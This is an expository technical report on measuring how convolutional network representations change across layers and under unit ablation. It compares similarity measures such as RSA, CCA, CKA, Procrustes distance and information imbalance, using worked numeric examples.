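# How representations change across the layers of convolutional networks, and how ablation alters that change

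## Convolutional networks, their layers and what ablation means

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers to produce a score for each category on a fixed list. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it. A layer's representation is the pattern of activations (output values) it produces over a fixed set of images. Two photographs of dogs can be far apart when compared as raw pixels but close together in the representation a few layers before the output. Researchers measure how representations change from layer to layer, and they remove parts of the network to find out what the change depends on.

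*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces the design of these networks to neuroscience. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar of light at one angle and one place, while complex cells still respond if the bar shifts slightly. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a working model based on these two cell types. A small convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits in 1989, but such networks were widely adopted only after 2012, when the eight-layer AlexNet far outperformed its rivals in a contest to classify photographs.

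### One image through a small network

Suppose a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, enters a network with two convolutional layers. The first layer has eight filters, each a 3×3 grid of weights. To apply a filter, the network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds the nine products and a constant called the bias. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation.

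A 3×3 filter with −1, 0, 1 in every row and a bias of zero gives a sum of 3 on a patch with black pixels (0) on the left and white pixels (1) on the right. It gives 0 on an evenly grey patch and −3 on a patch that runs from white to black. The sums from all locations form a grid called a channel, or feature map, which shows where the image changes from dark to light. Hadji and Wildes (2018) say in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* that such networks need far fewer weights than ordinary ones because they reuse the same filter at every location. This filter has nine weights, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel would have 784.

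A nonlinear function follows the convolution. It is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, two successive layers would be equivalent to one linear operation. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block of a channel. This halves the height and width and makes the exact position of an edge matter less.

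The second convolutional layer repeats the process on the eight pooled channels. Each of its filters spans all eight, so it has 3×3×8 = 72 weights, and it can respond to combinations of edges such as corners. Every value now depends on a larger area of the original image. At the end come fully connected layers, in which each unit takes a weighted sum over everything in the layer before:

h_j = F(b_j + Σ_i w_ij x_i)

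where x_i are the incoming values, w_ij the weights, b_j the bias and F the nonlinear function. The last layer has one unit per category. A function called softmax turns its ten scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the highest gives the label.

| Stage | Shape of the output | Values per image |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 |
| First convolution and ReLU | 28 × 28 × 8 | 6,272 |
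| Max-pooling | 14 × 14 × 8 | 1,568 |
| Second convolution and ReLU | 14 × 14 × 16 | 3,136 |
| Max-pooling | 7 × 7 × 16 | 784 |
| Fully connected layer | 32 | 32 |
| Class scores | 10 | 10 |

A training algorithm sets the filters by comparing the scores with the correct labels over many images and adjusting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Below, a unit means either one neuron of a fully connected layer or one whole channel of a convolutional layer.

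Larger networks usually add two more components. One is batch normalisation (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*), which subtracts each channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β, so that y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero). During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they are fixed, so if a channel is ablated, the network still rescales later channels with statistics from before the ablation.

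The other component is the skip connection, which adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output: y = F(x) + x. The layers in such a group, called a residual block, only have to learn F(x), the difference between the input and the desired output. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced skip connections in this form in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) because adding layers to plain networks made them worse. On a standard set of photographs, their plain 34-layer network gave the wrong top answer for 28.5% of images, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

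### Architectures and image sets

Much of the evidence on layers and ablation comes from a few families of networks. VGG, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, is a stack of layers with no skip connections, so everything a later layer receives has to pass through every layer before it. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built it from 3×3 filters throughout, with five max-pooling steps and three fully connected layers at the end. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

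ResNet is a family of networks that He and colleagues built from residual blocks, and the number in a name such as ResNet-50 counts the layers with weights. ConvNeXt is a later descendant that also has skip connections. To build it, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed a ResNet-50 piece by piece towards the design of vision transformers, the rival architecture of the time. They added 7×7 filters that each cover a single channel, replaced ReLU with the smoother GELU function, and replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from the current image. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 82.0%, though 2.7 points of that came from a better training recipe alone. Results about ReLU and batch normalisation in older ResNets therefore need retesting before anyone applies them to a ConvNeXt.

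The image sets differ a good deal in difficulty. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. It is easy enough that a network with only 30 hidden units labels 94.6% of the test digits correctly in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly receive them as crops of 224×224 pixels.

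### The activation matrix

To study a layer, a researcher runs a fixed set of N images through the network and records the layer's output for each. These outputs form an activation matrix with N rows, one per image, and D columns, one per activation value. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a representation as this matrix. For a fully connected layer, D is the number of units. A convolutional layer produces a three-dimensional block of values for each image, which researchers usually flatten into one row, so that D = height × width × channels. With 1,000 images, the first convolutional layer of the small network above gives a 1,000 × 6,272 matrix, and its fully connected layer gives a 1,000 × 32 matrix.

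Each row is an image's position in the layer's D-dimensional activation space, and each column shows how one value varies over the image set. Flattened matrices can be very large, with 224×224×64 columns, over three million, for the first layer of VGG. Researchers often average each channel over all positions instead, which leaves one column per channel but discards information about where a pattern occurred in the image. Two studies of the same layer may therefore use quite different matrices.

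Two layers cannot be compared by subtracting one matrix from the other, because their columns do not correspond. The matrices may differ in width, with 6,272 columns in one and 32 in the other, but the problem remains even when the widths match. In the small network, the image and the second pooling layer both have 784 values, yet column 300 is a pixel in one matrix and a position in a feature map in the other. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), a paper on an early method of comparison, observes that the neurons of different layers have "no natural correspondence". *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that this is also true of neurons in separately trained networks.

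Even within a layer, the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two channels, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer, doesn't change what the network computes. A sensible comparison has to give the same answer after such a swap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares the images with each other instead of comparing units. For N images, each layer yields an N×N table of how similar each pair of images is, and these tables have the same size and order for every layer, whatever its width.

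### Linear probes and ablation

A similarity table describes how a layer arranges the images, but it does not directly show whether the classes are easy to tell apart. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed measuring this with a linear probe, a separate linear classifier that takes a layer's activations h and predicts the label as softmax(Wh + b). Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer, and training it changes only W and b, not the network.

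A good probe score means that a linear classifier can extract the classes from that layer. It does not show that the network uses the same information in the same way. It also does not show that the layer added information about the label, because a layer computes its output from its input alone and can only make such information easier to extract. The score may not be due to training either. Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers of a small MNIST network with random weights.

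Ablation is an intervention that removes the influence of a unit, a group of units or a layer from a trained network to see what changes. The word comes from lesion studies, in which neuroscientists damage a piece of brain tissue in a controlled way and examine which abilities suffer. Meyes and colleagues give the example of ablating the cochlea in newborn cats, which revealed that the brain combines the sound from the two ears well before the pathways from ear to cortex are mature. In an artificial network, the simplest way to ablate a unit is to set its output to zero. Other replacement values are possible, and the choice affects the result.

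Meyes and colleagues removed one unit at a time from their 30-unit MNIST network by zeroing its incoming weights. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. An experimenter can remove every unit in turn and restore it each time, which is impossible in a brain.

In this report, the intact and ablated networks are the same trained network before and after units are removed, with no retraining in between. Pruning also removes units, but its purpose is to make a network smaller and faster. Machine-learning papers often use "ablation" to mean a comparison of designs, each trained from scratch, as Liu and colleagues do. We exclude retraining because networks adapt quickly. When Meyes and colleagues retrained a damaged VGG-19, it recovered most of its lost accuracy within a single round of training, even after severe damage to a layer.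 A comparison made after retraining would therefore measure the repair as well as the damage.

Researchers have traditionally measured an ablation's effect by how much accuracy the network loses, but accuracy depends only on the network's output. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations. An ablation that doesn't reduce accuracy may still rearrange the images' representations in several layers, and only a comparison of representations can detect this.

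### Three comparisons

Let A and B be the activation matrices of two successive layers in the intact network, and A′ and B′ those of the same two layers after an ablation, all for the same images. Let d be a measure of the distance between two representations. Three easily confused quantities then appear in the literature.

**The step in the intact network, d(A, B),** measures how much a layer rearranges the images it receives. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) describe the whole network as a path from pixels to labels, with each layer as one step. The length of a step depends on what counts as a layer. Lange and colleagues treat a whole residual block as one step, while Alain and Bengio placed probes on both sides of each convolution, ReLU and pooling operation in their small network.

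The **displacement of a layer**, d(A, A′), measures how far the ablation has moved that layer's representation. Layers before the ablation do not move, because information only flows forward when a network classifies an image. Displacement is also the only comparison that makes sense column by column, because without retraining each column still represents the same unit at the same position.

**The change in the step, d(A′, B′) − d(A, B),** shows whether a layer rearranges its input more or less than it did before the ablation. It is the most direct measure of how ablation alters the way the representation changes across layers. A large displacement does not imply a large change in the step. For example, if the lost channel separated smooth surfaces from rough ones and both layers lose this distinction, both are displaced, but the second may still rearrange its input as much as before.

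If d satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the step can change by at most the sum of the displacements, d(A, A′) + d(B, B′). With an intact step of 0.30 and displacements of 0.05 in each layer, the ablated step must lie between 0.20 and 0.40. With displacements of 0.50, the limit is too loose to be useful, and the step has to be measured. A step can also keep its length but change direction, so Lange and colleagues compute angles between steps as well as distances.

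## Scoring how alike two layers are

Measuring a step requires a rule that turns two layers' activation matrices, A and B, into a single number. Five kinds of rule are common: comparing tables of distances, canonical correlation, centered kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes distance and information imbalance. They can give conflicting results for the same pair of layers because each ignores different kinds of change.

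Four images and two very small layers are enough to show the disagreement. The images are of a cat outdoors, a cat indoors, a dog outdoors and a dog indoors. Layer 1 has a class unit, which responds only to cats, and a detail unit, which responds only to outdoor scenes. Layer 2 doubles the class unit and leaves the detail unit unchanged.

| Image | Layer 1: class unit | Layer 1: detail unit | Layer 2: class unit | Layer 2: detail unit |
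|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cat indoors | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog outdoors | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each image can be plotted as a point, with the class unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the detail unit's on the vertical axis. The four images form the corners of a square with sides of length 2 in layer 1, and of a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high in layer 2. The distance between the layers depends on how similar we consider these two arrangements to be.

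### Which changes a score ignores

Besides the order of the units, most scores ignore rotation (including mirror reflection), which turns the whole cloud of images in activation space without changing the distances between them. Most also ignore uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same number. Some ignore any invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch one direction more than another, turning a square into a rectangle, but it can't flatten any direction completely.

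Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that ignores all of these maps. The argument for this is that the next layer's weights can cancel such a map. Suppose an invertible matrix M changes the activations from A to AM. If the next layer's weights change from W to M⁻¹W, its weighted sums are AMM⁻¹W = AW, as before, so the network gives the same labels.

Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 that stretching matters. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. Networks trained from different random starting weights also develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information. Kornblith and colleagues therefore recommended a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling but not every invertible linear map. Ablation is another reason to use such a score, because the weights after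 the ablated part stay fixed and can't compensate for a stretch, so the stretch changes what the next layer computes.

Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is at the permissive extreme because no invertible transformation, linear or not, changes it. Kornblith and colleagues rejected it for comparing layers because, in a network whose layers are all invertible, every pair of layers would get the same score, even if the layers arranged the images very differently.

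### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, explains that RSA avoids having to match the neurons of one brain to those of another. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues noted in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) that the same procedure can compare successive stages within one model.

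The procedure computes a dissimilarity between every pair of rows of A, which gives an N×N table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). It does the same for B, then correlates the entries above the diagonal of one RDM with those of the other. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics of human visual object recognition* used 118 images, so each layer of the network had a 118×118 RDM with 6,903 distinct pairs.

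The dissimilarity can be the Euclidean distance between two rows. Another common choice is one minus their Pearson correlation, which *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* applied to flattened layer outputs. Correlation subtracts each image's average over the units and divides by its spread, so it ignores how strongly an image drives the layer overall. It is also sensitive to rotation, which changes each image's average over the units. Correlation can't be used in the example because the outdoor cat has the same value in both units of layer 1, which leaves no variation to correlate.

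Euclidean distances do work:

| Pair of images | Distance in layer 1 | Distance in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors, cat indoors | 2 | 2 |
| Cat outdoors, dog outdoors | 2 | 4 |
| Cat outdoors, dog indoors | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| Cat indoors, dog outdoors | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| Cat indoors, dog indoors | 2 | 4 |
| Dog outdoors, dog indoors | 2 | 2 |

RSA studies traditionally compare the tables using Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank and gives tied distances their average rank. From the top of the table to the bottom, the ranks are 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 2.5 in layer 1 and 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 in layer 2. Their correlation is 12/√192 = 0.87. The score is below 1 because in layer 1 a cat is as far from another cat as from a dog in the same setting, while in layer 2 it is closer to the other cat than to the dog.

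An RDM still records the exact size of every distance, which may be more detail than a comparison needs. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) argued that differences among very large distances matter little, because the images are already easy to tell apart, and that differences among very small distances may be measurement noise. They therefore set every distance below a lower threshold l to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold u to 1, and rescaled the rest as (d − l)/(u − l). When l and u nearly coincide, the rescaled RDM records little more than which images are neighbours.

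### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and projection weighting

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares units instead of images, but it can mix the units within each layer freely. After subtracting each column's mean, it finds the weighted sum of the units in A and the weighted sum of the units in B that correlate most strongly over the N images. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then finds the next best pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left.

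One calculation finds all the pairs at once. Define

Q_A = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2) and Q_B = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)

The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The usual summary is their mean, ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p)/p, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. The mean ranges from 0 to 1.

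Multiplying by (AᵀA)^(−1/2), a step called whitening, gives every direction in the layer the same variance, which removes any stretching. In the example, the centred class unit is (1, 1, −1, −1) in layer 1 and (2, 2, −2, −2) in layer 2, which correlate perfectly. The detail unit is the same in both layers. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and CCA scores the square and the rectangle as identical.

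Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for any two representations with at least as many independent columns as there are images. A weighted sum of that many independent columns can reproduce any pattern of values over the images, so a perfect match always exists. A CCA comparison of the small digit network's first convolutional layer would therefore be meaningless on 1,000 images, because the layer has 6,272 columns.

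Raghu and colleagues had partly addressed this in 2017 with singular vector CCA (SVCCA). It keeps just enough of each layer's highest-variance directions to account for 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. They regarded the discarded directions as mostly noise, and they had evidence that a few directions account for most of a layer's contribution. When they restricted a fully connected layer of 512 units to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, the network classified CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately as before.

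SVCCA is still unaffected by a linear map as long as the same directions remain after the 99% variance cutoff. This is why Raghu and colleagues found that the output of a batch normalisation layer was almost perfectly similar to the layer before it. Batch normalisation rescales each channel by a different amount, so a score that is sensitive to unequal stretching can show a substantial distance between the layer's input and output.

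The average in SVCCA also weights every surviving direction equally. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) tested whether this is reasonable by comparing a layer during training with its final state. Many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's accuracy had settled. The 100 directions that had stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept drifting, which suggested that the network did not need the drifting ones.

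They proposed projection-weighted CCA, which weights each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for:

α_i ∝ Σ_j |⟨h_i, a_j⟩|, score = Σ_i α_i ρ_i

Here h_i is the i-th weighted sum found by CCA in layer A, a_j is the column of unit j in the same layer, ⟨h_i, a_j⟩ is their dot product, and the weights α_i add up to 1. In a synthetic test with a shared signal and unrelated noise, the plain mean fell sharply as the noise took up more dimensions, while the weighted mean hardly changed. The SVCCA score fell less than the plain mean but more than the weighted mean.

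The weights come from layer A alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score. They also depend on the individual units, so rotating layer A can change it too. Neither swapping nor rotating changes the score in the two-unit example, because every correlation is 1 and so is any weighted average of them.

### Linear CKA, step by step

Linear CKA keeps the information about scale that CCA discards. Like RSA, it uses tables that compare images with each other, but the entries are dot products instead of distances. Kornblith and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on kernel methods, and *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) still counts CKA among the most widely used measures. Computing linear CKA for the two-unit example takes five steps.

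The first step is to subtract each unit's mean over the images. In layer 1 both means are 1, so the class unit becomes (1, 1, −1, −1) and the detail unit becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). In layer 2 the class unit has a mean of 2 and becomes (2, 2, −2, −2), while the detail unit again becomes (1, −1, 1, −1).

The second step is to take the dot product of every pair of rows in each centred matrix, which gives the Gram matrices K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ. For instance, the two cats are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) in layer 1, so their entry in K is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. In layer 2 they are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), so their entry in L is 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3. The entries in each row below are in the same order as the images.

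| Image | Row of K (layer 1) | Row of L (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 5, 3, −3, −5 |
| Cat indoors | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 3, 5, −5, −3 |
| Dog outdoors | 0, −2, 2, 0 | −3, −5, 5, 3 |
| Dog indoors | −2, 0, 0, 2 | −5, −3, 3, 5 |

The third step is to multiply matching entries of K and L and add the products. The first row gives 2×5 + 0×3 + 0×(−3) + (−2)×(−5) = 20. Each of the other three rows gives 20, so the total is 80. Dividing the total by (N − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, but the divisor cancels in the next step.

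Fourth, divide by the sizes of the two tables. The squared entries add up to 32 in K and 272 in L, so

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²) = 80 / √(32 × 272) = 5/√34 = 0.857

Because of this division, uniform scaling does not change the score. A score of 1 means the two tables are the same up to a constant factor.

Fifth, take the arccosine to get angular CKA: arccos(0.857) = 0.54 radians, or about 31 degrees.

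The same score can come from the units instead of the images, using the formula

CKA = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The class units have a dot product of 8 across the two layers, the detail units have one of 4, and the mixed pairs have 0, so the numerator is 8² + 4² = 80 again. This version saves computation when there are fewer units than images.

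To see why CKA separates the square from the rectangle when CCA does not, Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the score in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance:

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / (√(Σ λ_i²) √(Σ μ_j²))

where u_i and v_j are the principal components of the two layers over the images, and λ_i and μ_j measure how much variance each accounts for. Without the λ and μ weights, the numerator is the sum of squared canonical correlations. CKA is therefore CCA with most of the weight on the strongest directions. In layer 1 the class and detail directions have equal weights of 4 and 4, while in layer 2 they have 16 and 4, and this mismatch lowers the score.

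CKA and RSA are also closely related. Subtracting the row and column means from a matrix of squared Euclidean distances and multiplying by −½ gives the centred Gram matrix, so the distance matrix and the centred Gram matrix hold the same information. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to comparing RDMs after a whitening correction.

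Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten networks with the same ten-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for predicting one layer from the other by linear regression, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA. On transformers, whose layers were all equally wide, every score did better than chance and the gaps between scores were much smaller. The test is good evidence that CKA can identify corresponding layers of convolutional networks, but it does not show that the size of a CKA score reliably measures the length of a step, which is a harder requirement. The next section discusses how the score can be misleading.

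Another kernel, meaning another formula for the similarity of two rows, can replace the dot product. One example is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which emphasises close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with this kernel and the dot product, and *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) observes that researchers almost always use the linear version, which uses the dot product. The basic method also has to store the activations of every image at once, which can take a lot of memory. To avoid this, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, averaged HSIC over batches of 256 images, using an estimator whose expected value does not depend on the batch size, and divided only after averaging.

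Khandait and Gerken have also extended CKA to several scales. They convert each centred Gram matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk among the images, then compare where the two walks lead after t steps. With t = 1, this is ordinary CKA. In the two-unit example, t = 2 lowers the score from 0.857 to 0.750, because each extra step gives more weight to the class direction, which dominates layer 2. Their measures achieve the best results so far in several parts of a benchmark covering 14 architectures and 7 datasets, so plain CKA may not remain the default for long.

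### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes the geometry more literally. It rotates one cloud of images to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that is left:

d(A, B) = min over rotations Q of ‖A − BQ‖

Both matrices are centred first, and if one layer is narrower, columns of zeros make up the difference. No search over rotations is necessary. The best fit depends only on the sum of the singular values of AᵀB, written ‖AᵀB‖\*, and the distance follows from

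d² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖\*

In the example, ‖A‖² = 8, ‖B‖² = 20, and the singular values of AᵀB are 8 and 4. So d² = 8 + 20 − 24 = 4 and the distance is 2. The rectangle is already in the best position, so the distance comes from its extra width along the class direction.

This version counts uniform scaling as a change. The angle arccos(‖AᵀB‖\* / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)) ignores uniform scaling, and for these two layers it is arccos(12/√160) = 0.32 radians. Angular CKA gave a larger angle, 0.54, because CKA squares the singular values, which increases the influence of the strongest directions. Angles from the two measures are therefore not interchangeable.

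*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) showed that Procrustes distance belongs to a larger family of measures. Restricting Q to reorderings of the units gives the strictest measure, which requires a one-to-one match between units. Whitening both layers before the rotation gives CCA. Partial whitening gives measures between Procrustes distance and CCA, so a researcher can choose how much stretching to ignore.

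### Why a distance should satisfy the triangle inequality

CKA measures similarity, but studying the steps between layers requires a distance. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* uses the simplest conversion, 1 − CKA. This ranks pairs of layers correctly but can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose a third layer doubles the class unit again, making the rectangle 8 wide and 2 high.

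| Comparison | CKA | 1 − CKA | Angular CKA (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 0.8575 | 0.1425 | 0.540 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 0.9834 | 0.0166 | 0.183 |
| Sum of the two steps | | 0.1591 | 0.723 |
| Layer 1 to layer 3 directly | 0.7498 | 0.2502 | 0.723 |

When distance is measured by 1 − CKA, the path from layer 1 to layer 3 through layer 2 can be shorter than the direct path, which violates the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C). Adding up the steps between layers then doesn't give a meaningful path length, and how far ablation moves each of two layers doesn't limit how much the distance between them can change. Clustering is also less reliable, because two layers that are both close to a third need not be close to each other.

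Angular CKA avoids this because CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, each treated as a list of N² numbers. Dividing each list by its norm places it on a unit sphere, and the arccosine of CKA is the length of the shortest arc between the two points. Going through a third point cannot make the path shorter. In the example, the two arcs add up exactly to the direct one because all three layers lie on the same great circle.

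Williams and colleagues gave a short proof. Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ be three centred Gram matrices of length 1, with θ₁₂ the angle between K₁ and K₂, and so on. Split K₁ and K₃ into a part along K₂ and a part at right angles to it:

K₁ = K₂ cos θ₁₂ + U sin θ₁₂ and K₃ = K₂ cos θ₂₃ + V sin θ₂₃

where U and V have length 1 and are perpendicular to K₂. The dot product of K₁ and K₃ is then

cos θ₁₃ = cos θ₁₂ cos θ₂₃ + ⟨U, V⟩ sin θ₁₂ sin θ₂₃

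Since ⟨U, V⟩ is at least −1, the right-hand side is at least cos(θ₁₂ + θ₂₃). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so θ₁₃ ≤ θ₁₂ + θ₂₃.

The same correction works for the Procrustes angle and, between layers of equal width, for the mean canonical correlation. How much it matters depends on the data. Williams and colleagues looked for violations by a measure that subtracts a regularised mean correlation from 1. They found at least one violation in 17 of 1,128 pairs of recordings from 48 mouse brain regions, and in 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks from NAS-Bench-101, a large collection of image classifiers. RSA with Spearman's correlation also produced violations in 14 of the brain-region pairs. Williams and colleagues expected the problem to be worst where many representations are close together, because the arccosine bends most sharply near a similarity of 1. The representations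 in successive layers of a deep network are often this close.

A measure needs more than the triangle inequality to be useful. A rule that returns 0 for equivalent layers and 1 for all others satisfies it, but gives every change between layers the same length. Lange and colleagues therefore also required that the distance between two representations equal the length of the shortest continuous path between them. Angular CKA and the Procrustes angle both meet this condition. Of the three families of distance they tried, they found angular CKA the easiest to interpret. It runs from 0, when the representations match up to rotation and uniform scaling, to π/2 (1.57 radians), when CKA is 0.

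### Information imbalance

All the distances above are symmetric, but the relation between two layers may not be. If a layer discards the background of a photograph and keeps the animal, its output may be easy to predict from its input, while the input is hard to predict from the output. Information imbalance can capture this asymmetry. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for data in general, with examples from epidemiology and materials science.

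For each image, find its nearest neighbour in space A. Then sort all the other images by their distance from that image in space B, and note the neighbour's rank. Averaging this rank over all images gives

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × mean rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A

If every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B, the mean rank is 1 and Δ = 2/N, which is close to 0 for a large image set. If the two spaces are unrelated, the ranks average N/2 and Δ is about 1. Suppose the mean rank for 1,000 images is 12 from A to B and 150 from B to A. Then Δ(A → B) = 0.024 and Δ(B → A) = 0.30, so A predicts neighbourhoods in B much better than B predicts those in A.

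Glielmo and colleagues distinguished four cases by plotting the two values against each other. For the first three, they drew points from a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud that was ten times thinner along z than along x and y. Distances based on (x, y, z) and on (x, y) were equivalent because z hardly mattered. Distances based on x and on y were independent, with both values near 1. Distances based on x alone were contained in those based on all three coordinates, with a low value in one direction only. For the fourth case, they used a round four-dimensional cloud and compared two sets of three coordinates that had two in common. The sets shared part of their information equally, so both values were intermediate.

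Because the measure uses ranks, it is insensitive to changes of scale, as *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) points out. Rotation has no effect either, but stretching some directions more than others can change which images are neighbours. The measure also works for curved arrangements that a linear method would misjudge, since it depends only on each image's nearest neighbours.

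Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, chose imbalance over CKA for these reasons and estimated it on 10,000 images. In one of their comparisons, the result depended strongly on the direction of prediction. An early layer of iGPT, a transformer trained to predict pixels, predicted the neighbourhoods in a late layer of another transformer, DINOv2, with an imbalance of 0.92, hardly better than chance. In the other direction, a late layer of DINOv2 predicted the layers of iGPT with an imbalance of 0.6 or lower.

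Information imbalance has drawbacks as a measure of steps. It is not a distance, so the triangle inequality argument does not apply to it. It also needs many images and clear nearest neighbours. In layer 1 of the two-unit example, each image has two neighbours tied at distance 2, so none has a single nearest neighbour. With only four images, even a perfect match would score 2/4 = 0.5.

The table below lists what each measure ignores and the result it gives for the square and the rectangle. The entries for the CCA family and CKA follow the analysis by Kornblith and colleagues.

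| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Layer 1 against layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distances with Spearman's correlation | Yes | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| RSA, correlation distances | No | Yes | No | Undefined |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | If the same directions survive the cut | 1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | No | Yes | No | 1 |
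| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.857 |
| Angular CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.54 radians |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Procrustes angle | Yes | Yes | No | 0.32 radians |
| Information imbalance | Yes | Yes | No | Undefined (ties) |

### Flattening or averaging a channel

All of these scores also depend on how a convolutional layer is turned into a matrix. Lange and colleagues flattened each layer, while Morcos and colleagues averaged each channel over its positions. For the first convolutional layer of the small digit network, flattening gives 6,272 columns and averaging gives 8.

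Averaging a channel over its grid positions discards both the position of a pattern and the difference between one strong response and a weak response everywhere. For example, in a single channel with a 2×2 grid, one image might produce a 4 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, a second a 4 in the bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere, and a third a 1 in every position. Flattened, the rows are (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The first two images are 5.66 apart, although they contain the same pattern in different places, and each is 3.46 from the third. After averaging, all three images have the value 1.

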